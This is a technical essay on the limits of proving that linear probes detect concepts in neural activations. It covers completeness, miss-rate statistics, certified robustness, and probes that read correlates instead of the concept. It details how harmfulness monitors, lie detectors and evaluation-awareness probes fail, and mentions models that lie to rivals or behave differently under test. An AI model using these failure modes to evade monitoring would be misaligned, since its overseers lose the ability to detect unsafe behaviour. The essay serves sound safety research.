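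Guardedness is also defined over a distribution, whereas a proved bound covers a region, and a concept that is guarded across the whole distribution may not be guarded within part of it. If we keep only the inputs with positive x2 in the last example, the concept becomes "x2 is above 0.25", the two means differ, and a linear probe can classify it perfectly. A study by He and colleagues found the same effect in chest X-rays. They edited the activations of three image models so that chest tubes were linearly guarded across all patients. An attacker who used only the edited activations then did worse at guessing which patients had a tube than one who knew only the diagnosis, but tubes remained detectable among patients with the same diagnosis.

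Independence implies linear guardedness, but neither property implies that a particular score is constant or low. The score can vary with something unrelated to the concept and cross the threshold because of it. A bound on the score is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for absence of information.

### How Cheng and colleagues handled the premise

Cheng and colleagues encountered the completeness problem early in the verification literature, in their work on Audi's driving network. They used a classifier, which they called an input property characterizer, to stand in for "the road bends right". A verifier searched for an activation that the characterizer accepts and that makes the remaining layers steer far left. If no such activation exists, the network behaves safely on every image that the characterizer accepts.

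Extending this to every image of a right-hand bend requires the characterizer to be complete, meaning that it accepts all of them. Cheng and colleagues explicitly assume "perfect generalization", which means that a characterizer that makes no errors on the training data makes none on any possible input. This is stronger than the proof needs, because accepting a straight road by mistake only makes the verifier check more activations than necessary. Without completeness, however, the method can succeed merely because the characterizer rejects images it should accept. If it accepts nothing, for example, the verifier has no activations to check and finds no violation.

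They also consider what follows if the assumption is false. An input drawn at random falls into one of four cells, with these probabilities:

| | Has the property | Lacks the property |
|---|---|---|
| Characterizer accepts | α | β |
| Characterizer rejects | γ | 1 − α − β − γ |

The proof leaves out the inputs counted by γ, so Cheng and colleagues reduce the guarantee to a probability of 1 − γ. They also require the network to behave safely on any training images that have the property but that the characterizer rejects. Since γ is small for any rare property, the probability can be high even when the characterizer misses many of the images that have it. If 1% of images show a strong right-hand bend and the characterizer rejects half of those, the guarantee is still 99.5%.

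The same accounting gives no support to a claim of absence. If a proved bound holds throughout a region, the probe accepts no input there, so α and β are zero and γ reduces to the probability that an input in the region has the concept. The guarantee is then only that the concept is absent with probability one minus the probability that it is present, which is true whether or not the bound holds.

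Cheng and colleagues proved the property about steering far left, but only for activations within the range produced by their training images, which came from one stretch of the A9 motorway in Germany. Separate limits on each unit were often too loose, so they sometimes also recorded the smallest and largest difference between neighbouring units, which excludes some combinations that the separate limits allow. They could not prove that the network never suggests driving straight on when the road bends right. They suspected a real limitation of the network, though the verifier might instead have found activations that no camera image produces.

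Later work also used a learned stand-in for the concept, and made its role more explicit. In *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022) introduced "specification networks" as proxies for concepts such as a stop sign. For small networks trained on ten classes of traffic sign, they proved that whenever the specification network recognises a class, the classifier under test gives the same answer. The proof relates the two networks to each other, but not to actual signs. They recommend training the proxy on different data, preferably with a different architecture, so that the two networks are less likely to share errors. In *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024) include the stand-in in the definition, so that a model satisfies a specification only relative to a chosen map from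 concepts to scores. The map should "ideally" agree with human understanding, and they check this statistically.

### The cars in the next lane

When their classifier for traffic in adjacent lanes failed, Cheng and colleagues based their explanation on the information bottleneck theory. According to this theory, a network trained to produce a small output discards information the output does not need from its late layers. If that happened here, neighbouring cars do not affect the network's steering.

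The theory is too unsettled to support that inference. It rests on 2017 work with networks of at most seven layers. According to a short history in *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), those networks first gained information about the correct answer and then lost information about the input. *Information Bottleneck* (2021), an exact analysis of networks with rounded activations, found no such loss in hidden layers with ReLU units, and the Audi network's late layers are ReLU and normalization layers. But the same history mentions a 2019 result in which ReLU networks did lose information when the input mixed relevant and irrelevant material, as a camera image does. In *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, Nothnagel and Geiger (2026) trained 375 networks whose units are either on or off, which makes the information finite and measurable. In most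 experiments, the measured information about the input ended at least 25% below its peak. One layer trained on handwritten digits had mostly collapsed to ten patterns, one per digit. Networks can therefore discard a great deal of information, but these results don't show whether a given network has discarded a given concept.

Other networks keep much more information than their task requires. Song and Shmatikov (2019), in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, found that a network trained only to classify faces by gender had also learned to recognise race and individual identity. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, asked three vision-language models questions such as whether an image contains a blue sphere. Linear probes on the models' hidden layers recovered nearly everything else about the scene, including the colours and number of background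 objects. Those models have residual connections, which tend to preserve information from layer to layer, so a driving network without them may well discard more.

The failed classifier gives only a lower bound on the information in the activation. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) notes that reaching the true value requires a probe that matches the true distribution, and *Understanding Probe Behaviors through Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2023) adds that a linear probe's estimate often peaks in the middle layers. Near-chance accuracy close to the output may therefore reflect the limits of the probe. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports a similar failure in far more complex readers, language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Some of them developed blind spots for particular concepts that linear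 probes could still identify from the activations, even when the accompanying text was unrelated to the concept.

Cheng and colleagues suggest looking for a counterexample, with more data or adversarial changes to the images, and do not claim to have shown that the network is safe around neighbouring cars. If the late layers no longer carry information about neighbouring cars, no probe on those layers can prove that an image contains none. Suppose that the activation is independent of the concept and the probe is complete. The probe's output then reaches the threshold on every image with a neighbouring car and, by independence, on almost all images without one (all but a set of probability zero), so there is no bound below the threshold to prove for those images.

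## Can testing show that the probe misses nothing?

For most concepts, nobody can prove completeness, the premise that the probe's output reaches the threshold on every input that has the concept. The obvious alternative is to collect inputs that have the concept, run the probe on them and count the misses.

### How much a run without misses proves

Suppose the probe misses a share ε of the inputs that have the concept. If a tester draws N such inputs independently from one distribution, the probability of finding no miss is (1 − ε)^N. For ε = 5% and N = 59, this is about 4.8%. If the miss rate were 5% or more, 59 clean results in a row would therefore occur less than one time in twenty, and a tester who gets them can put the miss rate below 5% at 95% confidence. Solving (1 − ε)^N = 0.05 gives the general limit:

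ε = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N.

| Inputs with the concept, none missed | Upper limit on the miss rate, 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 59 | 5.0% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The limit never reaches zero, and even a low failure rate can produce failures over many actions. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) applies the formula to AI agents that act without human approval. In its example, 1,000 actions each have a 0.5% chance of failure, so the expected number of failures is five and the chance of at least one is 99.3%.

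A single miss substantially increases the number of trials needed. To show with 90% confidence that the failure rate is below 5%, *CORE-RL* (2026) requires 45 trials if none fails, 77 if one fails and 105 if two do. Rarer harms also require far more tests. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) considers a regulator who starts with even odds that a model is unsafe and thinks releasing an unsafe model is a hundred times as bad as delaying a safe one. The regulator would need at least 915 tests without a harmful result if the harm rate in question is 1 in 100, and 92,097 if it is 1 in 10,000.

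The same limits apply if the tester sets the threshold after scoring the sample, at the lowest score in it. Suppose a share ε of all inputs with the concept score below q. The threshold is above q only if all N sampled scores are above q, which again has probability (1 − ε)^N. The same argument, applied to the highest scores instead of the lowest, gives Gao's minimum of 59 examples without the concept.

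All of this requires independent inputs. Ten rewordings of one prompt may provide little more evidence than one prompt, and an input used to train the probe is not a fair test. In a benchmark for predicting refusals, Gao found that 207 of the 969 requests in the official test set were also in the training set. The tester must also fix N in advance, because anyone who keeps testing until they get 59 clean results in a row will eventually get them. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) gives a limit on a related probability, that of meeting a failure not seen before, and this limit remains valid whenever testing stops.

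### From a rate to a region

A low miss rate and a proved bound can be combined. If every score in a region R is below the threshold, every input in R that has the concept is a miss. At most a share ε of the inputs with the concept can therefore lie in R, and Bayes' rule gives

P(concept | R) ≤ ε · P(concept) / P(R).

Suppose 1% of all prompts have the concept, 10% of all prompts fall in R, and the probe has caught all 300 test prompts from the same traffic that had the concept. Then ε is at most 1%, and at most 0.1% of the prompts in R have the concept, compared with 1% overall. This is evidence that the concept is rarer in R, but it does not show that the concept is absent. Without the probe, a tester would have to label about 3,000 prompts from R, and find the concept in none, to reach the same limit.

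The formula gives no useful limit for small regions. If R receives one prompt in a million, the limit is 100, which excludes nothing because a probability cannot exceed 1. With these numbers, R must receive more than one prompt in 10,000 before the limit excludes anything. (The product ε · P(concept) is γ in Cheng and colleagues' notation.) The regions that verifiers can handle in language models, such as a small ball around one sentence's embeddings, receive far fewer than one prompt in 10,000. Such a ball also contains points that correspond to no text. No sample of prompts will include these points, and it is unclear what it would mean to label one.

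Even if a probe rarely misses, its misses can lie close to most inputs. *Adversarial Spheres* (2018) studied models that had to tell which of two concentric high-dimensional spheres a point lay on. The models classified most random points correctly, but most of those points were close to one they misclassified. A probe with the same kind of errors could pass thousands of random tests and still have a miss inside almost every ball that a verifier might examine.

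The difference between a guarantee for each input and a guarantee on average also matters for the certificates themselves. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) replaces a certificate that needs 1,950 runs of an image classifier per image with a check that needs one. The original certificate applies to the particular image being tested, while the check limits how often it will wrongly approve future images, to 5% on average in the paper's ImageNet test. This limit is "not conditional on any particular input, class, or subpopulation".

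### What calibration data can fix

The statistics work well when calibration and deployment data come from the same distribution. *ConformalGuard* (2026) set thresholds for language models used as classifiers, aiming for false alarms on 1% of inputs. Some thresholds came from conformal calibration, which uses the rank of each score among held-out examples, and these stayed within the target on data of the same kind. Thresholds from other common methods missed the target by about 1.2 percentage points on average.

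Gao examined how this can go wrong in four settings, with thresholds meant to keep the false alarm rate at or below 5% or 10%. The table shows the monitor that ranked examples best in each setting. In the first two, that monitor combined activations with features of the text. AUROC is the probability that a random example with the target property scores higher than a random example without it.

| What the monitor predicts | AUROC | Detected at the 5% limit | Detected at the 10% limit |
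|---|---|---|---|
| A prompt is high-stakes | 0.957 | 64% | 74% |
| The model will refuse | 0.935 | 72% | 78% |
| An agent will carry out an injected instruction | 0.922 | 0% | 11% |
| A browser agent will fail its task | 0.874 | no threshold | no threshold |

The browser setting had only 23 independent calibration examples without a failure, and even a 10% limit needs 29, so the method set no threshold. More data would fix that. The first two settings had enough examples, but the scores of the two classes overlapped too much for a strict threshold to catch everything. More calibration data would locate the threshold more precisely but would not separate the scores.

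The calibration and test data also differed in the third setting. The threshold for a last-token probe should have kept the false alarm rate below 8.9% with 95% confidence. On new tasks, with the model, probe and threshold unchanged, the rate was 18.7%. Gao calculates that a rate this high would occur less than 0.2% of the time if both sets of tasks came from the same distribution. A limit on the miss rate depends on the same assumption, and it can fail in the same way if the probe relies on something that changes between the test set and the region.

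When scores overlap, reducing misses can make absence impossible to prove. A tester can always reduce misses by lowering the threshold, but the verifier must then prove that every score in the region stays below the new threshold. This is impossible if harmless inputs in the region score as high as the lowest-scoring inputs with the concept. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026), a study of probes that predict when a robot will fail, addresses this conflict with a procedure that tests each threshold against one limit on false alarms and another on misses. The procedure abstains if no threshold satisfies both.

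### Testing whole regions of harmful activations

Proving that every activation in a harmful region scores above the threshold would prove part of the completeness premise. Kezins and colleagues tried to do this with their boxes for three classifiers of harmful text, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. Each classifier ends in a weighted sum of the last layer's activation, so it is a linear probe on that layer, although training also changed the earlier layers. The thresholds apply after the score is converted to a probability, and this conversion doesn't change how the inputs rank.

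The boxes enclose the activations of 10,000 harmful exchanges from ToxiGen, a dataset of machine-generated hate speech. Kezins and colleagues aligned each box with the directions in which the activations vary most, and rotated the probe's weights to match, which leaves every score the same. The earlier formula for the highest score in a box, with its last term subtracted instead of added, gives the lowest:

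s_min = w·c + b − Σ|w_i|·r_i.

The box passes if s_min, after conversion, is above the threshold.

A box can fail even when every example in it scores above 0, because other points in the box may score below 0. The probe fitted by hand in the first section had weights (2, 1) and offset −5.5, and its three training examples with the concept had activations (3, 1), (2, 2) and (4, 3). All three score above 0. The smallest box around them runs from 2 to 4 in the first coordinate and from 1 to 3 in the second, and its corner (2, 1) scores −0.5.

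None of the real models passed. Kezins and colleagues tried one large box per model and then smaller boxes around clusters of similar activations. Every configuration contained points below the threshold, whether balanced or pessimistic.

| Model | Balanced threshold | Pessimistic threshold | Lowest score among the 10,000 harmful exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.48 | 0.13 | 0.070 |
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.002 |
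| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.003 |

The last column is stronger evidence than the boxes. If any of the 10,000 activations scores below the threshold, a box drawn around all of them must fail, and running the classifier is enough to find such an exchange. Exchanges found this way are also real texts, whereas a failing corner of a box may be an activation that no text produces. The GPT-2 box also contained many benign exchanges, which a good classifier should score below the threshold, so its failure alone would not show that the classifier missed anything.

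A test with no misses is weak evidence about the lowest score, as the Llama classifier shows. It caught all 100 harmful prompts in its evaluation set, which puts the miss rate below 3% at 95% confidence if the prompts are a random sample. That bound still allows nearly 300 misses in 10,000 exchanges, and in the larger set from the same dataset, at least one exchange scored 0.003. An argument for absence depends on the estimate of the lowest score, which more data can lower but not raise. Here the estimate fell from 0.80 to 0.003 when the sample grew.

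Kezins and colleagues also replaced the boxes with a probability model that described the harmful activations as a mixture of up to three Gaussian distributions (bell curves in many dimensions). A weighted sum of Gaussian variables is also Gaussian, so for a component with mean μ and covariance Σ, the score has mean w·μ + b and variance wᵀΣw. These two values determine the share of the component's scores above the threshold. At the balanced threshold, the share was 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. At the pessimistic threshold, it was 98%, 80% and 100%.

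These "probabilistic certificates" are estimates of the detection rate, and their accuracy depends on how well the Gaussians fit. BERT's 100% is rounded, and one of the exchanges used to fit the model scored 0.070, below the pessimistic threshold of 0.13. At the balanced threshold, the Gaussian model estimates a 55% detection rate for BERT, but the classifier caught 86% of the 100 evaluation prompts. Counting how many of the 10,000 exchanges scored above the threshold would have been simpler and required no assumption about the shape of the score distribution.

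Even a box that passed would have supplied only part of the premise, because the proof covers the final weighted sum and does not establish which texts produce activations inside the box. Kezins and colleagues built boxes from 9,900 exchanges and counted how many of the other 100 fell inside. The GPT-2 box contained 83 and the Llama box only 23, and using smaller boxes raised Llama's figure to 28 at most. Even a perfect certificate for Llama's boxes would therefore not have covered most new examples of the same kind of harm.

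The sample defines harm as toxicity, so other kinds of harm, such as self-harm or weapons advice, produce no box and receive no guarantee. The labels are also open to doubt. One low-scoring exchange pairs a list of sexist remarks with a reply about newspaper articles, and whether it counts as harmful depends on whether the label describes the prompt or the reply.

### Certified outputs and changing labels

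An early version of this problem appeared in image recognition. Most research on adversarial examples concerns small changes to an image that alter the classifier's answer but not what the image shows. A robustness certificate proves that no change within a given radius alters the answer. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues studied the opposite failure, in which what the image shows changes but the answer stays the same. They called such images invariance-based adversarial examples (*Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, 2018).

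"Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability" describes a classifier that can run backwards. Its final vector contained 1,000 class scores and many other numbers that played no part in the classification. The researchers combined the class scores from one image with the remaining numbers from another, then ran the network in reverse. The result looked like the second image but had exactly the class scores of the first. The network's accuracy was ordinary for its time, with an error rate of 29.5% on ImageNet compared with 28.7% for the standard VGG19. A search on a conventional network also found images that looked like one image but had nearly the same class scores as another.

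Those changes could be of any size. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, showed that the failure also occurs inside regions that a proof covers. They examined a classifier of handwritten digits. For 87% of test images, a certificate guarantees that the classifier gives the original label as long as no pixel changes by more than 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. They altered 100 images within that limit using an algorithm and 50 more using a pixel editor, then asked 40 people what the altered images showed.

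For 37% of the automated images and 88% of the handmade ones, at least 70% of the people who saw the image agreed that it now showed a different digit. The classifier kept the original label on 96% of the automated images, as the certificate would suggest. It agreed with the people on 63% of the automated images and 12% of the handmade ones. The proof was correct, but the region it covered included images whose digit had changed without changing the classifier's output.

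Tramèr and colleagues also proved that choosing better regions is not easy. They say a distance is aligned with human judgement if every image with the same label as x is closer to x than any image with a different label. With such a distance, anyone could classify a new image correctly by copying the label of its nearest labelled neighbour. Finding the distance is therefore as hard as solving the classification problem.

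Later work reduced the problem but did not remove it. In *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022) trained image classifiers to ignore changes that preserve the label and to respond partly to changes that may alter it. In *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023) trained a digit classifier on both kinds of attack at once. It classified 79% of ordinary adversarial examples and 71% of invariance-based ones correctly, compared with 89% and 58% after training on ordinary ones alone. They also found that the algorithm of Tramèr and colleagues gave unreliable labels for training, and had ten people relabel 500 of its images.

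The trade-off also appears in text. In *Balanced Adversarial Training*, Chen, Ji and Evans (2022) used a certified training method to make BERT ignore synonyms when judging whether one sentence follows from another. This cut the success rate of attacks that swap in synonyms from 36% to 11%, but raised the success rate of attacks that swap in an antonym, which usually changes the right answer, from 56% to 63%. Their own method, which also trains on antonyms, reduced the success rate of antonym attacks to about 35%, while synonym attacks succeeded about 26% of the time.

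Defenders of certification accept that it depends on an assumption about labels. In *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) prove that certified accuracy is a lower bound on accuracy under attack if the true label is constant within the certified radius of every image. They consider this assumption mild for images, but it is much less plausible for text, where replacing one word can turn a harmless request into a harmful one. They also reject using a second model to judge whether two inputs mean the same thing, because an attacker might fool both models at once.

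Even for images, the assumption can fail at radii that researchers use. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) predicted that classifiers' accuracy on attacked images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, would level off at about 90% however large the models became. From a small test with human volunteers, they estimated that human accuracy would also level off near 90%, because some of the attacks had changed what the pictures showed.

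## Does the probe read the concept or something that accompanies it?

A probe's misses are often systematic. In its training data, harmful requests may tend to contain violent words, lies may follow an instruction to lie, and test questions may come with four options. Each of these features is a correlate, meaning it accompanies the concept in the training data but is not the concept itself. A probe that relies on a correlate can give a low score when the correlate is absent, even if the concept is present. A proof that the score stays low may then show only that the correlate is absent.

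### How a correlate gets weight

Suppose a layer produces two numbers. The first is 1 if a prompt is harmful and 0 if it isn't, so the concept can be read perfectly from this number. The second is 3 if the prompt contains a violent word and 0 if it doesn't. In the training data, every harmful prompt contains a violent word and no harmless prompt does, so the activations are (1, 3) for harmful prompts and (0, 0) for harmless ones.

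Many probes separate these two points, including one that uses only the first number. Training tends to produce the probe with the widest margin, which has the smallest weights that give every training example with the concept a score of at least 1 and every example without it a score of at most −1. Logistic regression gives the same direction when the examples are separable and the penalty on large weights is small. Here the result is w = (0.2, 0.6) and b = −1. The correlate gets three times the weight of the concept because its values are three times as far apart. The difference between the class means points in the same direction.

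| Prompt | Activation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, violent word | (1, 3) | 1 |
| Harmless, no violent word | (0, 0) | −1 |
| Harmful, no violent word | (1, 0) | −0.8 |
| Harmless, violent word | (0, 3) | 0.8 |

In a region where the first number lies between 0 and 1 and the second between 0 and 0.5, the highest score is 0.2·1 + 0.6·0.5 − 1 = −0.5, so the score provably stays below a threshold of 0. But the region contains (1, 0), a harmful prompt without a violent word. The concept is present there, the layer represents it clearly, and a probe with weights (2, 0) and offset −1 would detect it.

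The bound is also easiest to prove where it is least informative. Without a violent word, the score stays below the threshold unless the first number reaches 5. A verifier will therefore tend to succeed in regions that lack the correlate, which is where this probe misses the concept.

Adding one exception to the training data, a harmful prompt with activation (1, 0), would fix this example. The widest-margin weights would become (2, 0), so violent words would no longer affect the score. But real activations have thousands of coordinates, which give the probe another way to fit exceptions. Suppose the exception also has a 5 in a third coordinate that is 0 for every other training prompt, perhaps because it mentions an unusual name. The weights are then about (0.26, 0.58, 0.35), with b still −1. This probe classifies all the training prompts correctly, but the exception's positive score comes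 mainly from the unusual name. The next harmful prompt with neither a violent word nor that name, (1, 0, 0), scores −0.74. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) describes the same pattern in simulations, where probes classify most examples by the correlate and fit the exceptions with noise.

*Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves a more general result. Even when a probe that reads only the concept makes no errors, a widest-margin probe will always use other features as well if they separate the few training examples closest to the first probe's threshold. Giving these features some weight widens the margin without improving accuracy. The proof assumes that the concept and the other features occupy separate coordinates, which should make it easy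 for a probe to read only the concept.

### Early evidence from language tasks

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) studies probes that label words with their parts of speech. Many words nearly always have the same part of speech, so a probe can do well by recognising the word itself. The paper's control task assigns each distinct word one of 45 tags at random and keeps that tag in every sentence, so a probe can succeed at it only by identifying the word and memorising its tag.

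On the first layer of ELMo, a 2018 language model, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two scores selectivity, which was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the network. The linear probe memorised less, but its 71.2% on the random tags still reflects a lot of memorisation. On ELMo's second layer, a linear probe scored slightly lower on the real tags, at 96.6%, but its selectivity was higher, at 31.4 points. The first layer's small advantage on the real tags may therefore come from word identity, which is easier to read there.

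A control task measures what a probe can memorise, which may differ from what it relies on for the real labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) objects to the method's assumption that random labels are unrelated to the representation. The paper tested a probe that prompts the model, and this probe scored 74.5% on random tags. That score would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. Belinkov adds that control tasks suit properties of single words, and that it is less clear how to design them for properties of whole sentences, such as harmfulness.

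One way to check is to build a control around a suspected correlate. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for probes that predict whether copying an internal state from a model's written reasoning into another run will produce the right answer. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so position is a likely correlate. The control shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, so a probe can use only position. The real probes beat the controls by an average of 0.28 in AUROC on one model and 0.26 on another, so they read something beyond position. This rules out only one correlate, and researchers can test others this way only if they already suspect them.

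Kumar and colleagues tested whether probes for a concept also read features correlated with it. They trained text classifiers on data in which the concept never varied, so using it could not help the classifiers. They then fitted a probe for the concept, removed the probe's direction from the activations, and repeated these two steps. This made the classifiers worse, which would not have happened if the probes had read only the concept.

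In one task, the classifier judged whether one sentence contradicts another, and the concept was the presence of a negation word such as "never". Whenever contradiction and negation were correlated in the probe's training data, the classifier's accuracy eventually fell to chance. On two sets of tweets, with the author's gender and race as the concepts, accuracy fell below 60%. Kumar and colleagues also prove that repeated deletion will eventually destroy any representation, so the final accuracy is weak evidence by itself. On synthetic sentences, accuracy fell faster as the correlation became stronger, which is stronger evidence.

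### Awareness of being evaluated

Researchers also train probes to detect whether a language model can distinguish a test from ordinary use, since a model that can tell the difference might behave better when tested. The training data are usually benchmark questions and real conversations, which differ in format as well as purpose. Devbunova (2026) varied format and purpose independently in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, using Llama-3.1-8B. A standard probe was trained only on benchmark-style evaluations and casual conversations, and a second probe was trained on all four combinations of format and purpose. The table gives the share of prompts that each probe classified as evaluations.

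| Purpose and format | Standard probe | Probe trained on all four |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation, benchmark format | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Evaluation, casual format | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Ordinary use, casual format | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary use, benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

As in the worked example, the standard probe detects the format and misses every casual evaluation. Devbunova matched the lengths of the two training sets, so length does not explain this. The probe raised almost no false alarms on ordinary prompts rewritten in an academic tone without the benchmark layout, so the layout matters more than the style.

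These results also give a real example in which a bound is true but the conclusion that the concept is absent is false. Devbunova's test computed every score, so if 0.0% means that none of the casual prompts reached the threshold, it proves that the standard probe stays below the threshold on a list that includes many evaluations. The second probe separates these casual evaluations from ordinary conversation almost perfectly, so the activations do differ, although one could dispute the labels because the casual evaluations are opening lines from a dialogue benchmark that Devbunova treats only as a stand-in.

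### Harmful requests

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, found misses on a similar scale in probes for harmful requests. They trained each probe on one set of harmful prompts and one of harmless prompts, then tested it on new prompts from the same sets and on HarmBench and AdvBench, two collections that contain only harmful prompts. Accuracy on those two collections is therefore the share of harmful prompts the probe caught.

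| Model | Harmful training set | Same sets | HarmBench | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.5% | 29.0% | 41.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.6% | 30.5% | 43.4% |

Part of the explanation is probably grammatical. The harmless training prompts came from Alpaca, a collection of instructions, while ForbiddenQuestions contains questions. A probe could separate the two by classifying questions as harmful and instructions as harmless, and it would then miss harmful instructions.

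Wang and colleagues tested this kind of explanation by changing the meaning of harmful prompts while keeping their form. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Probes that had correctly classified at least 98.6% of the original harmful prompts raised false alarms on most of the harmless versions, classifying only 8–37% correctly. Rewording the same harmless content brought accuracy back to 83–100%. The probes also raised false alarms on 40–80% of harmless prompts with alarming vocabulary, such as a question about killing a Python process.

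When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models directly whether prompts were harmful, the models correctly classified at least 96.5% of each set of prompts, including HarmBench and AdvBench. The models could evidently tell that the prompts were harmful, but the probes did not read that information. Neither probing a different layer nor replacing the linear probe with a small neural network solved the problem.

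### Truth and lies

Probes for honesty can depend on exact wording. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) tested an honesty probe on five models and found an AUROC of at least 0.9997 on questions in their original wording. The paper also tested the probe on 106 held-out questions that were reworded without changing their meaning, by replacing individual words, restructuring the sentences, or translating them into another language and back. On these, AUROC fell to between 0.52 and 0.59, where 0.5 is chance.

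Instructions are another likely correlate, since researchers often produce lies for training data by telling a model to lie. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) asked language models to play characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. Their first test compared a character's false answers with true answers the model gave as an ordinary assistant. A probe could do well there by reading the instruction to play a character. Their second test placed both answers after the same character instruction. In a separate compliance test, the true answer broke a formatting rule and the false one followed it. For example, a model told to answer 7 + 6 in square brackets might be given "(13)" and "[11]".

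The table shows AUROC on Llama-3.3-70B for four earlier probes and for a new one that von Klinski and colleagues trained.

| Probe | Different instructions | Same instruction | Truth against compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and dishonest instructions (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Follow-up question "Did you lie?" (Cooney) | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false statements in a chat (Marks/Bürger) | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
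| True and false replies to the same prompt (Cundy) | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

Two of these probes fell below chance when the instruction no longer revealed the answer. The other two barely changed, which counts in their favour, but both failed when truth conflicted with compliance. An AUROC of 0.032 means that false answers nearly always scored as more truthful than true ones. Only one of the earlier probes in the study scored above chance on compliance, and in the first test it tended to score false answers above true ones.

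Sometimes truth and its correlate have the same training labels. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) designed a game in which a prompt gives a model a secret bit, 0 or 1, that the model should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. On ally trials, the true bit and the answer the game requires are always the same, so training a probe for either one uses the same labels and produces the same weights. On rival trials, the two are opposites, so that probe's AUROC for truth and its AUROC for the required answer must add up to 1.

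Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it answered falsely on every rival trial in the evaluation. A truth probe fitted on ally trials scored 0.006 on rival trials, and one fitted on both kinds scored 1.000. A probe can therefore score very low even when the information is perfectly readable. However, the second probe also had about twice as much training data, and the prompt states the bit outright, so the result does not show how easily a probe could find a truth that the model had to infer.

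Ordinary validation would not have revealed the problem. In a related test on Llama-3.1-8B, Jayabahu compared two truth probes fitted under different system prompts. Both scored perfectly on new ally trials, but on the same rival trials one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986.

A probe can also transfer poorly because the concept's own signal weakens on unusual text, even if the probe doesn't rely on a correlate. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) added typos to true and false statements, changed their word order and translated them. They trained more than 2,000 new probes on the altered text instead of reusing the old ones. The new probes also separated true from false less well as the text became less like ordinary writing, even for questions that the model could answer correctly. In the worked example, if the first number fell from 1 to 0.4, the probe that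 reads only that number would score 2·0.4 − 1 = −0.2.

### What better training can achieve

The simplest remedy is to train the probe on data in which the concept and its correlate don't always occur together. Devbunova's second probe and the new lie detector were both trained this way. To train the lie detector, von Klinski and colleagues added questions with an instruction to answer falsely, so that true answers violated the instruction and were unlikely. The detector's perfect score on compliance was expected, but its results on the characters are better evidence because its training data contained no such characters. Across three models, it scored at least 0.900 in both character tests.

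Another approach uses matched pairs, which differ as little as possible apart from the concept. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a probe built from 16 pairs of prompts with the same task, style, length and topic, one worded as a test and the other as ordinary use. This removes the format problem that Devbunova found. But the test versions may mention a benchmark explicitly, so the probe could be detecting that wording and could miss a test that isn't labeled as one.

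Useful directions often exist even when a probe fails to find them. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a deception probe on role-play and tested it on three other kinds of deception. Its AUROC was 0.874, 0.706 and 0.606, while probes trained on the target data reached 0.87 to 0.95. Restricting the role-play probe to 8–15 well-chosen directions closed most of the gap, but choosing them required labelled examples from the target data. When they instead had a language model choose directions from descriptions of what each seemed to represent, the second score rose from 0.706 to 0.881, but the third rose only from 0.606 to 0.662.

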